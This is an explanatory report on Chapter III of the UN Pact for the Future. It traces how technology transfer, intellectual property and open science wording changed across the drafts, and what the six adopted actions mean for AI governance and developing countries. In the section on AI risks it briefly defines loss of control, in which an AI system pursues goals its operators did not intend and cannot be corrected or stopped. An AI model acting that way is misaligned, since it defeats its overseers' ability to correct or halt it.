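# The science, technology and innovation chapter of the UN Pact for the Future and what it means for AI

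## The Pact for the Future and how its technology chapter began

The Pact for the Future is a political agreement among the member states of the United Nations, adopted by the General Assembly as resolution 79/1 on 22 September 2024. It has 56 actions in five chapters, which cover sustainable development and its financing; peace and security; science, technology, innovation and digital cooperation; young people and future generations; and the reform of global governance. Chapter III, on technology, has only three introductory paragraphs and six actions, numbered 28 to 33. The Pact also has two annexes, which states negotiated separately. The Global Digital Compact covers digital technology, data and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), and the other annex is a Declaration on Future Generations.

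Governments adopted the Pact at the Summit of the Future, a two-day meeting at UN headquarters in New York. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed the summit in a 2021 report called *Our Common Agenda*, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future* (2024). A year later the Assembly decided that the summit should produce a "concise, action-oriented" document, which states should agree on by consensus before the leaders arrived. Two ambassadors, Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia, served as co-facilitators, who draft the text and revise it after hearing states' complaints but cannot impose it. Sweden and Zambia did the same work for the Compact, and Jamaica and the Netherlands for the Declaration, according to Global Policy Watch's *2024 Summit of the Future* (2023).

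Consensus here means that nobody formally objects, even if some delegations are unhappy with the text. Co-facilitators often test for it with a silence procedure, in which they circulate a draft with a deadline and treat it as agreed unless a delegation "breaks silence" by objecting in time. Since any delegation can do this, even a minority has leverage over the wording.

### What a resolution can require of states

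Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can bind members on the organisation's own affairs, such as the budget and each member's share of it, but on most other matters it can only make recommendations. A government that ignores the Pact's technology chapter therefore breaks no law, and no court can use the chapter to make it share a patent or pay for a laboratory. States reaffirm their commitment "to act in accordance with international law" in the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), but the treaties they have joined already bind them. The Assembly has more authority over the UN itself and can, for instance, ask the Secretary-General for a report or create a new body.

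Governments can also join a consensus while disowning part of it. The United Nations' *99th plenary meeting* (2023), the official record of one Assembly session, records that Russia accepted a resolution on water, then dissociated itself from a single paragraph whose wording it found unclear.

Diplomats spent more than a year arguing over the wording of a text that nobody has to obey, probably because it could set a precedent. UN negotiators like to start from language that everyone has already accepted, so a phrase that gets into one resolution tends to come back in the next. In the same session, for example, Spain, speaking for the European Union, supported a resolution on cooperation with the Caribbean Community but declared that its climate paragraph "cannot be used as a basis for future negotiations".

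Russia tabled a last-minute amendment to the Pact, and the Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it. The motion carried by 143 votes to 7 with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations meeting report, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Five months earlier, the EU's ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, had told delegates that "we are not negotiating a UN resolution, but a Pact for the Future", as Raja (2024) reported in *"Pact for the Future" must respond to Global South's expectations*. His remark is a reasonable description of the Pact's ambition, but legally the delegates were negotiating a resolution.

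### Technology transfer and the patent question

Technology transfer means passing equipment, designs, rights or know-how from those who hold them to those who lack them. A company that sells a wind turbine abroad transfers a little technology, but it transfers much more if it also licenses the design and trains local engineers to build the next one. UN texts usually add the condition that transfer take place on "mutually agreed terms", which both the holder and the recipient must accept. In practice this mostly means a commercial contract, which the holder is free to refuse.

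A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making or selling an invention for a fixed period. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), in force since 1995, requires its members to offer patents lasting at least 20 years from filing. It also covers copyright and trade secrets. Unlike the Pact, TRIPS is a binding treaty, but it leaves governments some discretion in how they apply it, through what trade lawyers call the TRIPS flexibilities. The best known is the compulsory licence, by which a government lets someone use a patent without the owner's consent.

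India issued a compulsory licence for sorafenib, a drug for liver and kidney cancer, in March 2012. The German company Bayer held the Indian patent and charged about 280,000 rupees (some 5,500 dollars) for a month's treatment. An Indian manufacturer, Natco, had asked Bayer for a licence and failed to get one. The patent office then allowed Natco to make the drug for sale in India at no more than 8,880 rupees a month, and ordered it to pay Bayer a royalty of 6 per cent of sales. Bayer kept its patent but could no longer stop Natco from making the drug.

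That power to refuse is the barrier for developing countries. An owner can refuse a licence, price it out of reach, or forbid the licensee to export. Syam (2026) argues more broadly, in *Towards a Development-Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1*, that WTO members have never collectively examined whether TRIPS delivers the technology transfer it names among its objectives. He works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank that developing countries own and run, so his paper presents one side of the case. TRIPS requires a periodic review, and in 2000 the WTO's General Council decided that the review should address the agreement's effect on developing countries' trade and development prospects. Members have since examined one another's patent laws country by country.

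Technology-exporting states base their argument on the owner's incentives. A firm that has spent years on research will hesitate to show its designs to a foreign partner that can copy them and leave the partnership. An enforceable patent makes it safe to license, so on this view protection encourages firms to share technology in the first place. A stronger and more practical argument is that a compulsory licence grants legal permission to use a technology but doesn't transfer the know-how.

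Natco could use its licence because its chemists already knew how to make sorafenib. When the essential knowledge consists of trade secrets or engineers' unwritten know-how, a recipient needs the holder's cooperation, which is hard to compel. These points do not resolve the complaint about price.

### The baseline of 2015

Both sides in the later dispute appealed to the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the 17-goal plan that all UN members adopted in 2015. Its target 17.7 commits them to promoting the development of environmentally sound technologies and their spread to developing countries. The terms should be "favourable", and may be "concessional and preferential", but only "as mutually agreed". Environmentally sound technologies pollute less or use resources more sustainably.

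The sentence is a compromise. "Favourable", "concessional" and "preferential" all suggest a price below the market rate, which is what developing countries wanted, but "as mutually agreed" lets the technology's holder refuse. The target also covers only one class of technology, which would leave out most medicines and software.

### August 2023: silence broken

Talks on the Pact began with what should have been a procedural question about which subjects it would cover. A draft decision on the summit's scope that Dodds (2023) posted in *Draft UN Decision for the scope of the Summit for the Future* had no technology chapter as such. Its third chapter was simply "Digital Cooperation", and the chapter on development covered technology transfer, with the qualifier "mutually agreed".

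By 15 August the co-facilitators had widened the third chapter to cover science, technology and innovation and moved technology transfer into it. The new wording in the United Nations' *Draft decision (rev.3)* (2023) was "facilitate voluntary technology transfer on mutually agreed terms to developing countries". They put this draft under a silence procedure, which meant it would be considered agreed unless a member state objected by the evening of 18 August.

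On 17 August the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, sent the co-facilitators a letter of objection. The Group later said in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2023) that it had objected to "excessive and negative caveating of technology transfer language" that went beyond the 2030 Agenda.

The Group's objection was partly fair. "Mutually agreed" was not new, since it is in target 17.7. But "voluntary" is not in the target, and the draft kept the condition of mutual agreement while dropping the favourable, concessional and preferential terms that developing countries had received in exchange for it. However, the draft no longer confined transfer to environmentally sound technologies, which on paper was a gain for them.

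Delegations broke silence on six of the draft's 24 elements, including the one on technology transfer, according to a letter from the co-facilitators published by the United Nations (2023). The co-facilitators did not specify which delegations had objected to which elements. The Stimson Center's *Decision on the Scope of the Summit of the Future* (2023) lists human rights, gender equality and unilateral sanctions among the other disputed topics. The co-facilitators responded by deleting every element, including the 18 that nobody had opposed, and keeping only the chapter titles.

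The Assembly adopted this stripped-down decision on 1 September 2023. Cuba, speaking for the G77 and China, said its chapters had "no substance whatever" but that the text was at least a minimum common ground. Bangladesh regretted losing the gains of five months' work. When the real negotiations began, the technology chapter had an agreed title but no agreed text on technology transfer.

### December 2023: the opening positions

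On 11 December delegations met to say what the chapter should contain. Cuba, again speaking for the G77 and China, asked for "concrete solutions" on technology transfer and for new, additional and predictable funding. The Group wanted the chapter to call for the use of existing flexibilities in intellectual property rules. It also wanted states to consider further flexibilities, beyond those TRIPS already allows, that would help developing countries meet global environmental objectives. The Group asked for recognition that "technological monopolies and other unfair practices" could hold back innovation, but it proposed no remedy more specific than working together for an open and fair environment.

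The Group gave AI its own paragraph, which asked for the full and equal participation of all countries in decisions on international AI governance and tied this to technology transfer on favourable terms. The link makes sense, because a say in these decisions is worth less to a country that cannot get the technology. AI was also a fairly new subject for the Group. Its Havana declaration on science and technology, issued three months earlier, had not mentioned AI, as Digital Watch noted in *Havana declaration*.

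The EU spoke at the same meeting, and several candidate countries aligned themselves with its statement. It argued in the *EU Statement* (2023) that protecting and enforcing intellectual property "not only allows but encourages and enhances" the spread of technology, because it creates trust and incentives. Both the EU and the G77 drew on Article 7 of TRIPS, under which intellectual property protection should contribute to innovation and to the transfer of technology, in a manner conducive to social and economic welfare. The G77 read "should" as setting a standard that the system has yet to meet, while the EU presented the article's aims as a description of how the system already works.

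The EU also wanted the chapter to support research data that others can find and reuse, academic freedom, and more girls in science education and women in scientific leadership. Above all, it wanted human rights to govern how people design and use technology. For AI, that meant due diligence and safeguards covering both companies and public authorities, in line with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

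The United States had set out its view in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. When the committee adopted a resolution on information technology that autumn, the American delegate referred colleagues to his delegation's general statement of 9 November on trade and technology transfer, according to the UN minutes. The United States had long held in that committee that "technology transfer" in any UN text means voluntary transfer on mutually agreed terms, which is almost word for word the August phrase that the G77 had rejected. In its written contribution on the Compact, the United States asked for something "appropriately scoped and rights-respecting".

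The positions of Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are clearest at the WTO. When Colombia, India and others pressed in 2024 for the overdue review of TRIPS, these three joined the EU, the United States and Canada in favouring a narrow review of how each country applies the agreement. According to Syam, they worried that a wider review would make consensus harder and overburden members. Developing countries suspected that a narrow one would turn into an inspection of their own patent laws. The line-up is the same as for the Pact, but the dispute concerned a different text in a different organisation, so it is only indirect evidence of what the three wanted from the Pact.

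### Dividing the work with the Compact

The G77 and the EU both wanted the chapter to say little about digital cooperation, but for different reasons. The G77 proposed only a placeholder on the subject, since the Global Digital Compact would deal with it. The EU wanted a "concise reference" to the Compact and no duplication. The G77 wanted the space for science, technology and innovation, and so for technology transfer. The EU cared a great deal about the Compact, devoted most of its speech to it, and insisted that neither text should rank above the other.

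The G77 had raised AI as a matter for the chapter, while the EU dealt with it under the Compact. The Compact's co-facilitators had already cited the rapid progress of AI as a reason for a global framework in a September letter on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2023).

The adopted chapter mostly follows the second course. Its introduction, in the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation and digital cooperation*, names AI among the technologies that are "dramatically changing our world". It promises to manage the risks through international cooperation and refers the reader to the annexed Compact, which contains most of the Pact's provisions on governing AI. The chapter itself still covers the disputed question of who gets technology and on what terms.

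## Negotiating technology transfer and intellectual property in 2024

Leendertse and Gertze issued the first full text of the Pact, the zero draft, on 26 January 2024 and revised it five times before the summit. Their language on technology transfer, taken from the 2030 Agenda, was almost the same at the end as at the start. They began with a vague phrase about balance on intellectual property, expanded it into an action that leaned towards enforcement, and then cut the action nine days before the leaders met.

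| Draft | Intellectual property | Technology transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January | "efficient, adequate, balanced and effective intellectual property framework" | "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed" |
| Rev.1, 14 May | "uphold intellectual property rights and apply flexibilities when we can" | Same terms, now in the list of things states "agree to" do |
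| Rev.2, 17 July | Title: "uphold intellectual property rights". Below it: "the right of Member States to use the flexibilities contained therein" | Same terms, moved to the introductory paragraph |
| Rev.3, 27 August | Title as in Rev.2, with a softer link between flexibilities and access | No "concessional and preferential terms" |
| Rev.4, 13 September | No action | "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed" |

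### The intellectual property action

The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) addressed intellectual property in part of one sentence. The co-facilitators listed a "balanced and effective" framework among the conditions that attract private investment, "while encouraging access to science, technology and innovation by developing countries". This wording committed nobody to anything, because governments that want stricter patents and those that want looser ones can both call their position balanced.

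Marvin Ikondere of Uganda gave the G77's reaction on 7 February. He said the chapter had to cover the "means of implementation" (UN language for the finance, technology and training needed to carry out development promises), and in particular "technology and knowledge transfer". He also wanted it to recognise that flexibilities in intellectual property are "very important to face future global shocks". In December the G77 had tied its request for further flexibilities to environmental goals. "Global shocks" probably meant pandemics, which were behind developing countries' most recent grievance.

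Delegations then added so many proposals that the working text grew to more than 230 pages. The co-facilitators cut it to 20 pages for Rev.1, as Munoz Tellez, Danish and colleagues recount in *Will the Pact for the Future Advance a Common Global Agenda* (2025), a South Centre paper. Despite the cuts, the co-facilitators gave intellectual property its own action.

That action seems to combine the two opening positions without reconciling them. In Rev.1 of the United Nations text, states would protect and enforce intellectual property rights to "build trust and encourage and enhance" the spread of technology, which is very close to what the EU had said in December. They would also "apply the flexibilities" in international law so that developing countries could deploy new technologies, which is roughly what the G77 had asked for. But under the action's title, states would apply them only "when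 we can", which is an odd condition because WTO members already have the right to use these flexibilities.

In July, the co-facilitators weakened the G77's half of the text, which dealt with flexibilities. The title in Rev.2 of the United Nations text mentioned only upholding intellectual property rights. Flexibilities still appeared further down, where states would uphold their existing agreements, "including the right of Member States to use the flexibilities". Under Rev.1, governments would have agreed to apply flexibilities, but under Rev.2 they would only have acknowledged their right to do so. The half on enforcement kept the verbs "protect and enforce".

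Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer who has worked on intellectual property and medicines for more than 30 years, criticized the Rev.2 wording of the action in Medicines Law & Policy's *UN "Pact for the Future" intellectual property actions need revision* (2024). She objected that the drafters saw no tension between enforcing patents and the next action, on human rights, although UN bodies had argued for decades about patents and the right to health. She also objected that they ignored the public money behind many inventions. By her figure, governments put more than 90 billion dollars into COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, yet the makers of most of the vaccines never shared the technology needed to produce them in poorer countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a pool for sharing such technology, but it never held any vaccine technology.

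't Hoen also cited the example of HIV. Around 2000, antiretroviral drugs were not available in the developing world, where more than 30 million people with HIV lived. Cheap generic versions arrived only after campaigners and governments had removed patent barriers. She concluded that the drafters had relied on "obsolete insights" about what patents do.

Her case is strong for medicines, but the chapter covers all technology. Overriding a patent helps most with medicines, because a competent chemist can often copy a pill. But an AI developer can keep its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as a trade secret, and a compulsory patent licence would not force it to hand them over. 't Hoen also says little about the other half of the Rev.2 action, in which states would have reaffirmed their right to use flexibilities such as the compulsory licence that Natco obtained.

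The co-facilitators removed both halves in Rev.4. Global Radar's *Pact for the Future Rev.4* (2024), a blog review of the chapter, reported that they had left the issue to the Global Digital Compact. The deletion did not change anyone's legal position, because TRIPS still requires patents and allows compulsory licences, but it left both camps without a sentence to quote in the next negotiation.

Removing the enforcement clause also had a side effect for AI. The clause had referred to transferring "technology" in general, but the chapter's remaining promise on transfer covered only environmentally sound technologies. Some AI systems might qualify, such as one that cuts a power grid's losses, but most would not.

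### The transfer sentence

Each action in the Pact has an introductory paragraph followed by a list of things that states agree or decide to do. In Rev.1 the co-facilitators put technology transfer in the list, so states would have agreed to "accelerate the transfer" of environmentally sound technologies on concessional and preferential terms. In Rev.2 they moved it to the introduction, where states "reiterate the need" to do so. This weakened the commitment, although the zero draft had also used "reiterate".

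Rev.3 was worse for developing countries because it dropped the concessional and preferential terms. A year earlier, the G77 had broken the silence procedure over a draft that left out the same terms. The co-facilitators restored them in Rev.4, and leaders adopted the sentence in that form.

The Pact's sentence on transferring environmentally sound technologies is nearly a copy of target 17.7 of the 2030 Agenda. In 2015 states undertook to "promote the development, transfer, dissemination and diffusion" of these technologies, and in 2024 they reiterated "the need to accelerate the transfer" of them. The rest of the two sentences is identical. "Accelerate" is new, but the sentence sets no deadline, specifies no funding and names no body to check whether transfer has sped up. The G77 arguably got what it demanded in August 2023, which was language no more restrictive than the 2030 Agenda, but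 it did not get the "concrete solutions" it had asked for in February.

A less conspicuous clause, on capacity-building, may matter more than the sentence on technology transfer. In Rev.1 states called on developed countries to help with "knowledge sharing, technical assistance, financing, joint international research and personnel training". In Rev.2 the co-facilitators cut this to only a promise of more capacity-building, but the full list was back by Rev.4. Unlike the transfer sentence, the clause is among the things states "decide to" do. Training and joint research also let people pass on the unwritten know-how that a patent licence leaves out.

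### Open science and non-discrimination

Two other phrases affected access to technology. The zero draft committed states to "scaling up the use of open science", which broadly means making research papers, data and methods free for others to read and reuse. Rev.1 did not mention open science. Creative Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation, the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) and three other groups objected to the omission in an *Open Letter on Open Science in the Pact for the Future* (2024). They also wanted the word "balanced" restored to the intellectual property clause.

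IFLA (2024) publicised the letter on 12 July. Under Rev.2, which came out five days later, states would support "policies towards open science and open innovation and know-how". The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the text, but five days is very little time to change a UN text, and the EU had been asking since December for research data that others can find and reuse. The signatories made no progress on intellectual property.

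They also objected that the chapter kept treating technology as something that moves from North to South, when researchers in the South often work on neglected problems and find new ways of sharing knowledge. They wanted researchers to collaborate more in all directions, and innovation to travel from South to North as well. This is a fair point about research, but it helps less when a country needs a turbine or a vaccine line that only a few firms currently know how to build.

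In February, Ikondere asked for an "open, fair, inclusive, and non-discriminatory environment" for science and technology, and the co-facilitators put almost exactly these words into Rev.1. They removed "non-discriminatory" in Rev.2, leaving "open, fair, and inclusive", and the wording was the same in Rev.4.

The cut came without explanation, but export controls and sanctions are the most likely reason. A government that bars sales of advanced chips to only some countries would find a promise of non-discrimination awkward, even a non-binding one. Cuba, Iran, Russia and Syria, all under American sanctions, were among the states that later complained most about the omission.

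### Who broke silence

In their covering letter to Rev.3 (United Nations, 2024), the co-facilitators thanked delegations for "bridging proposals", many of which they had adopted. They put the draft under a silence procedure until 3 September. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2024) reports that several delegations objected before the deadline, and that UN officials told civil society groups on 5 September that the talks would continue.

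The co-facilitators explained when they issued Rev.4 that half of the previous text had gone unopposed and that "several groups and delegations" had broken silence on other parts. Munoz Tellez and colleagues report 20 contested paragraphs. They may have confused the text with the Declaration on Future Generations, for which IISD gives the same number and on which delegations had broken silence in August.

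No public record appears to show who objected to the intellectual property action. Developing countries had reason to oppose a pledge to enforce patents under a title about helping them, and technology exporters may have disliked any mention of flexibilities. Switzerland, home to large drug companies, later said that it "deeply" regretted the deletion. This makes it somewhat more likely that critics of the patent system had the action removed, but it is only one country's reaction, and the co-facilitators may have dropped the action because both sides disliked it.

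The format of the talks helps to explain the gap. Delegations gave their views to the co-facilitators, who then produced the next version of the text. The delegations did not negotiate it line by line with one another. Pakistan later complained about this on behalf of a group of 16 like-minded states, among them China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Russia, and said that it should set no precedent. Line-by-line talks might well have failed to produce a text by September, but they would have made it harder to drop a whole action without anyone having to defend the decision.

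By the last round, the chapter was no longer in dispute. The like-minded group objected to three paragraphs of Rev.5 under the silence procedure (Global Policy Forum, 2024), all of them outside the chapter. One concerned the principle that countries have common but differentiated responsibilities for sustainable development, and the others dealt with sovereign debt and climate finance. Leaders adopted the Pact on 22 September, after the Assembly set aside Russia's amendment.

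### The statements of 7 October 2024

The President of the Assembly had invited states to put further views on record in a debate two weeks later, and several used it to state how they interpreted the text. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), the American delegate said his government understood the language on transfer to mean "voluntary technology transfers on mutually agreed terms". He added that the Pact created no rights or obligations under international law.

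The G77 had successfully opposed the word "voluntary" in August 2023, and the adopted sentence does not include it. Israel also used the word, saying that any transfer should rest on voluntary and mutually agreed terms. The United Kingdom did too, though in discussing the Compact, calling voluntary transfer the "principal and most effective means of disseminating innovation".

Egypt and Switzerland were unhappy with the same deletion for opposite reasons. Egypt regretted that states had failed to agree on "ambitious language" about applying existing flexibilities and exploring further ones, which would have let governments in developing countries support their digital industries. Switzerland thought a document of this importance should have recognised the value of protecting intellectual property.

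Pakistan, again for the like-minded group, regretted the loss of the reference to a "non-discriminatory" environment, which it described as agreed language. Syria complained that neither of the Pact's annexes mentioned "unilateral coercive measures" (sanctions imposed without UN approval) or their effects on technology transfer. Türkiye had wanted recognition for the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, a UN body that helps the poorest states with technology. Argentina, under President Javier Milei, dissociated itself from the whole Pact.

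### What "mutually agreed" leaves

The South Centre's researchers judge that the Pact as a whole contains few commitments that would change anything. The sentence on technology transfer seems an easy example. On this view, its final three words, "as mutually agreed", cancel the rest because they let the technology's owner veto the favourable terms. The owner is usually a company, which did not negotiate the Pact and has no obligations under it.

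The COVID-19 vaccines support that reading. It is hard to imagine a stronger case for sharing know-how, and public funders had taken on much of the risk, yet only the makers of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine passed theirs to manufacturers in developing countries. Moderna promised to build a factory in Africa and later dropped the plan, as 't Hoen recounts. BioNTech is building one in Rwanda with the help of a $145 million grant from a public-private vaccine fund.

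But AstraZeneca's transfer was voluntary too, and it reached manufacturers because the company was willing to teach them. Lenacapavir, an HIV drug made by the American company Gilead, is a more recent test of the voluntary approach. When 't Hoen wrote in September 2024, Gilead was charging 42,250 dollars per person per year and refusing to license the drug through the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that negotiates such licences. In October it licensed six generic manufacturers directly, without royalties, to supply 120 mostly poorer countries. It left out Brazil and several other middle-income countries with many HIV patients. Voluntary licensing achieved a great deal in this case, but Gilead decided who benefited and acted under heavy public pressure.

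So the British delegate was probably right that voluntary deals are the main way technology spreads. Whether they are the most effective way depends on the owner's willingness to share, and the owner of a scarce technology often profits from refusing. Removing the owner's veto would not fully solve the problem either. In a study of technology transfer and climate change, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) found that transfer was too slow despite many international commitments, and named patent protection as only one of many reasons.

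What governments left out weakens the sentence more than the three words do. The adopted text contains no undertaking to help obtain an owner's consent. A government can do this by paying for licences, or by making sharing a condition of a research grant, so that the company agrees before the invention exists. Such grant conditions would count as "mutually agreed" by any reading. A panel appointed by the then Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, recommended them in 2016, and 't Hoen urged the Pact's drafters to take them up.

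The American interpretation would narrow the sentence further. "As mutually agreed" can describe the terms of a transfer that two parties have chosen to make, without ruling out other kinds. "Voluntary" suggests that any transfer without the owner's consent is illegitimate, including compulsory licences, which TRIPS allows. This is probably why the G77 accepted "as mutually agreed" and opposed "voluntary".

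Negotiators had the same argument over the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which, unlike the Pact, is a treaty. Rich countries insisted on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms", according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine that campaigns for developing countries' interests. In *WHO*, a report for the same publisher, Gopakumar (2025) blamed the EU for a session in April 2025 that ran for nearly 24 hours without agreement on technology transfer. Within days negotiators settled on "as mutually agreed". A footnote defined this as "willingly undertaken" but preserved countries' rights under other treaties. Developing countries accepted wording close to "voluntary", but they can still use the TRIPS flexibilities to get around it.

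The Pact has no such footnote, so each side can keep interpreting the sentence in its own way. In April 2026 the UN's Commission on Population and Development ended its session on technology and research without an agreed outcome. Technology transfer between North and South was a major point of disagreement, according to PEAH's *The System Isn't Stalling. It's Being Rewritten* (2026), an insider's account of the session.

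## What the six adopted actions say and how they apply to AI

In Actions 28 to 32, the member states "decide to" do 17 things, and in Action 33 they make two requests of the Secretary-General. None of these 19 items includes a deadline, a sum of money or an indicator of success. The table follows the adopted text published by the United Nations.

| Action | Subject | Items | Main verbs | Anyone singled out to act |
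|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Responsible use, use of evidence, talent | 3 | foster, increase, encourage | Nobody |
| 29 | Support for developing countries | 7 | ensure, increase, support, strengthen, scale up, attract, promote | Developed countries and better-off developing ones |
| 30 | Human rights | 4 | ensure, integrate, seize | Companies, which states "call on" |
| 31 | Women and girls | 2 | address | Nobody |
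| 32 | Indigenous, traditional and local knowledge | 1 | foster | Nobody |
| 33 | The UN's own role | 2 | request | The Secretary-General |

In Rev.1 of the United Nations text, states would only "agree to" do these things. The co-facilitators changed this to "decide" in Rev.2, which sounds firmer but makes no legal difference. The verb that follows matters more. A government can fulfil a decision to "encourage" talent mobility by giving a speech. Three of the decisions begin with "ensure", the strongest verb in the chapter, but in them states promise results that no single government controls, such as ethical conduct in all scientific research.

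Without indicators, it is hard to tell whether anyone has kept these promises. According to the UN's *Informal Interactive Dialogue on the Implementation of the Pact for the Future* (2025), Guy Ryder, the UN's policy chief, told delegations in May 2025 that the Pact mixes prescriptive points with statements of intent that have "unspecified timelines". All 17 decisions in the technology chapter are statements of intent. The only date that applies to them is September 2028, when leaders are due to review the whole Pact.

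Researchers have tried to fill the gap with indicators from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Global Governance Innovation Network's *Pact for the Future Monitoring Toolkit* (2025) estimates that more than half of the Pact's commitments could use them. But it warns that many of these indicators lack data, and that the Pact's language is so broad that anyone measuring progress has to guess what states intended. For the decision to "scale up" research finance, for instance, an analyst would have to choose a starting year, whose money to count and what figure would amount to success.

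### AI and its risks

AI appears once in the chapter, in the introduction, where states call it and other digital technologies "enablers of sustainable development" and say they will manage their risks. The zero draft did not mention AI in this chapter. The co-facilitators added AI in Rev.1 and the word "enablers" in Rev.2.

The actions apply to AI through general terms, mainly "new and emerging technologies" in Action 30 and "emerging and open-source technologies" in Action 29. The introduction lists AI among emerging technologies, so both terms almost certainly cover it. General wording has the advantage of also covering future technologies. The drawback is that states promised nothing specific to AI, such as testing a powerful model before its release or reporting accidents.

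The introduction lists some risks of technology. It can deepen divides within and between countries and between men and women, entrench discrimination and inequality, and harm human rights and progress on development. The co-facilitators toned this passage down in Rev.2 of the text, where "risks" became "potential risks" and technology no longer "threatened" human rights but could "adversely impact" them.

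These are mostly risks of unfair distribution or unfair treatment. The chapter does not mention large-scale accidents, the use of AI to help make biological weapons, or loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. At the start of the Pact, leaders mention "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but do not connect them to AI. A delegation could fairly argue that the promise to manage "the risks" of emerging technologies covers loss of control too, but none of the 17 decisions sets out what a government should do about it. The omission fits the opening positions of December 2023, when the G77 pressed for access to technology and the EU for human rights.

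Action 27, at the end of the Pact's security chapter, covers military AI, and the drafters weakened it considerably. The zero draft would have committed states to concluding "without delay" a binding treaty against lethal weapons that work without human control, and Rev.1 set a deadline of 2026. Rev.2 replaced this with urgent "discussions" to develop "an instrument", and by Rev.4 the co-facilitators had added "without prejudging its nature", which leaves room for a non-binding political declaration. The phrase came from the 2023 mandate of a group of government experts in Geneva (quoted in UN, 2025), so states were in effect promising to continue talks they had already begun. For other military uses of AI, states would "identify and address" the risks in Rev.4 but "continue to assess" them in the final text. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, responded that the instrument "must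 be legally binding". By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts' chair told a UN meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. They passed the matter to a review conference scheduled for November.

### Action 28: responsible use, evidence and talent

States open Action 28 by promising to "promote the responsible and ethical use" of science and technology, guided by equity and solidarity. They then decide to foster an open, fair and inclusive environment for scientific cooperation, to make more use of scientific evidence in policymaking, and to encourage skilled people to move between countries while helping developing countries keep their own. None of these three decisions deals with ethics, and states do not define "responsible" or "ethical".

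The decision on evidence is the clearest of the three. A government writing an AI law could act on it by consulting researchers who test AI systems. The International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, cites the decision in support of its Science Missions for Sustainability programme. The Council can use Action 28 to ask for support, but no government has to provide any.

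The decision on talent aims to make it easier for researchers to move between countries, but this could worsen the losses of poor countries that train machine-learning researchers and may see them leave for laboratories abroad. States also promise to help such countries offer suitable working conditions and prevent a brain drain, though few public universities could match the salaries that AI companies can offer. The two aims are compatible if researchers return after some years or work with colleagues at home, which is presumably why the text refers to "mobility and circulation".

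### Action 29: support for developing countries

Action 29 has the most decisions and comes closest to specifying who should provide what to whom. States decide to increase their capacity-building efforts, "in particular" those of developed countries and of developing countries "in a position to do so". Rev.1 had called only on developed countries. The broader wording lets donors argue that large emerging economies, such as China, should also contribute.

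The funding decision is looser, with states agreeing to "scale up financing from all sources" for research and research infrastructure. The phrase "from all sources", which was not in Rev.1, allows private investment and loans to count alongside grants. The G77 had asked for new, additional and predictable funding, but this wording does not require funding to be any of these.

Other decisions cover open-source technology and open science, cooperation among developing countries and between North and South, private investment, and stable supply chains. By Rev.4 the co-facilitators had added "peacefully" to the introductory paragraph, so that states would support developing countries to "peacefully harness" technology, though no similar condition applies to countries that already have the technology.

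### What a government without AI capacity could ask for

Suppose a government has no large data centre and only a handful of AI specialists. It wants a model that works well in the country's main language and can help nurses in rural clinics. The sentence on accelerating technology transfer would not help, because it covers only environmentally sound technologies and a model for nurses is not one.

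A developing country's best argument for getting help is the decision on capacity-building, which promises help "tailored to specific needs, policies and priorities of developing countries". Its government could ask a richer one for university places, or for engineers to work with its health ministry. The richer government could reply that it already runs such a programme and is increasing its efforts. That reply would be hard to disprove because the decision sets no baseline or target.

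The government could also adapt a model whose developer has published the weights to the local language. States have decided to "support the development, deployment and sustainable use" of open-source technologies, which would cover help with this work. But the decision doesn't require any company to publish a model, and even with a free model, the government would still need computers to run it and people who can check its medical advice.

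A government that needs computers for AI could turn to the decision on research finance, because a computing centre is research infrastructure. Several neighbouring countries could share a centre under the decision on cooperation among developing countries, but they would still have to find someone to pay for it. If another government restricted exports of the chips, they could cite the promise to "promote and maintain stable and resilient global supply chains". The exporter could answer that it was protecting its own supply, and they could not cite a promise of non-discrimination because the co-facilitators had removed it.

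This government can cite agreed language from the chapter for almost everything it might request, except a transfer of the AI technology itself. That may help in talks with a donor or a development bank. Training people is probably the easiest request to win, since it costs far less than a data centre and no company has to give up anything it owns.

### Action 30: ethics and human rights

Action 30 contains the chapter's main rules on ethics, and the co-facilitators strengthened them during the negotiations. In Rev.1, states would have ensured that research was "responsible" and respected human rights. In the adopted text, research must be "responsible and ethical" and protect and promote all human rights.

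This decision covers "all scientific and technological research", so on its face it applies to a company's AI laboratory as much as to a university. That is ambitious, because ethics committees usually review research on human subjects, and an experiment in training a model may involve none. The decision also protects the "autonomy, freedom and safety" of researchers. States did not say which goal should prevail when the two conflict, as they can when a researcher wants to publish a method that would make AI systems more dangerous if misused.

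Next, states decide that whoever writes regulations or sets norms for new technologies should take human rights into account. This is the provision most relevant to AI regulation. Rev.1 covered only norm-setting, and the co-facilitators added regulation in Rev.2. The decision covers national AI laws and probably also technical standards. But it doesn't specify what the rules should achieve, so a government could satisfy it by requiring companies to test hiring software for discrimination, or merely by inviting a human rights expert to one hearing.

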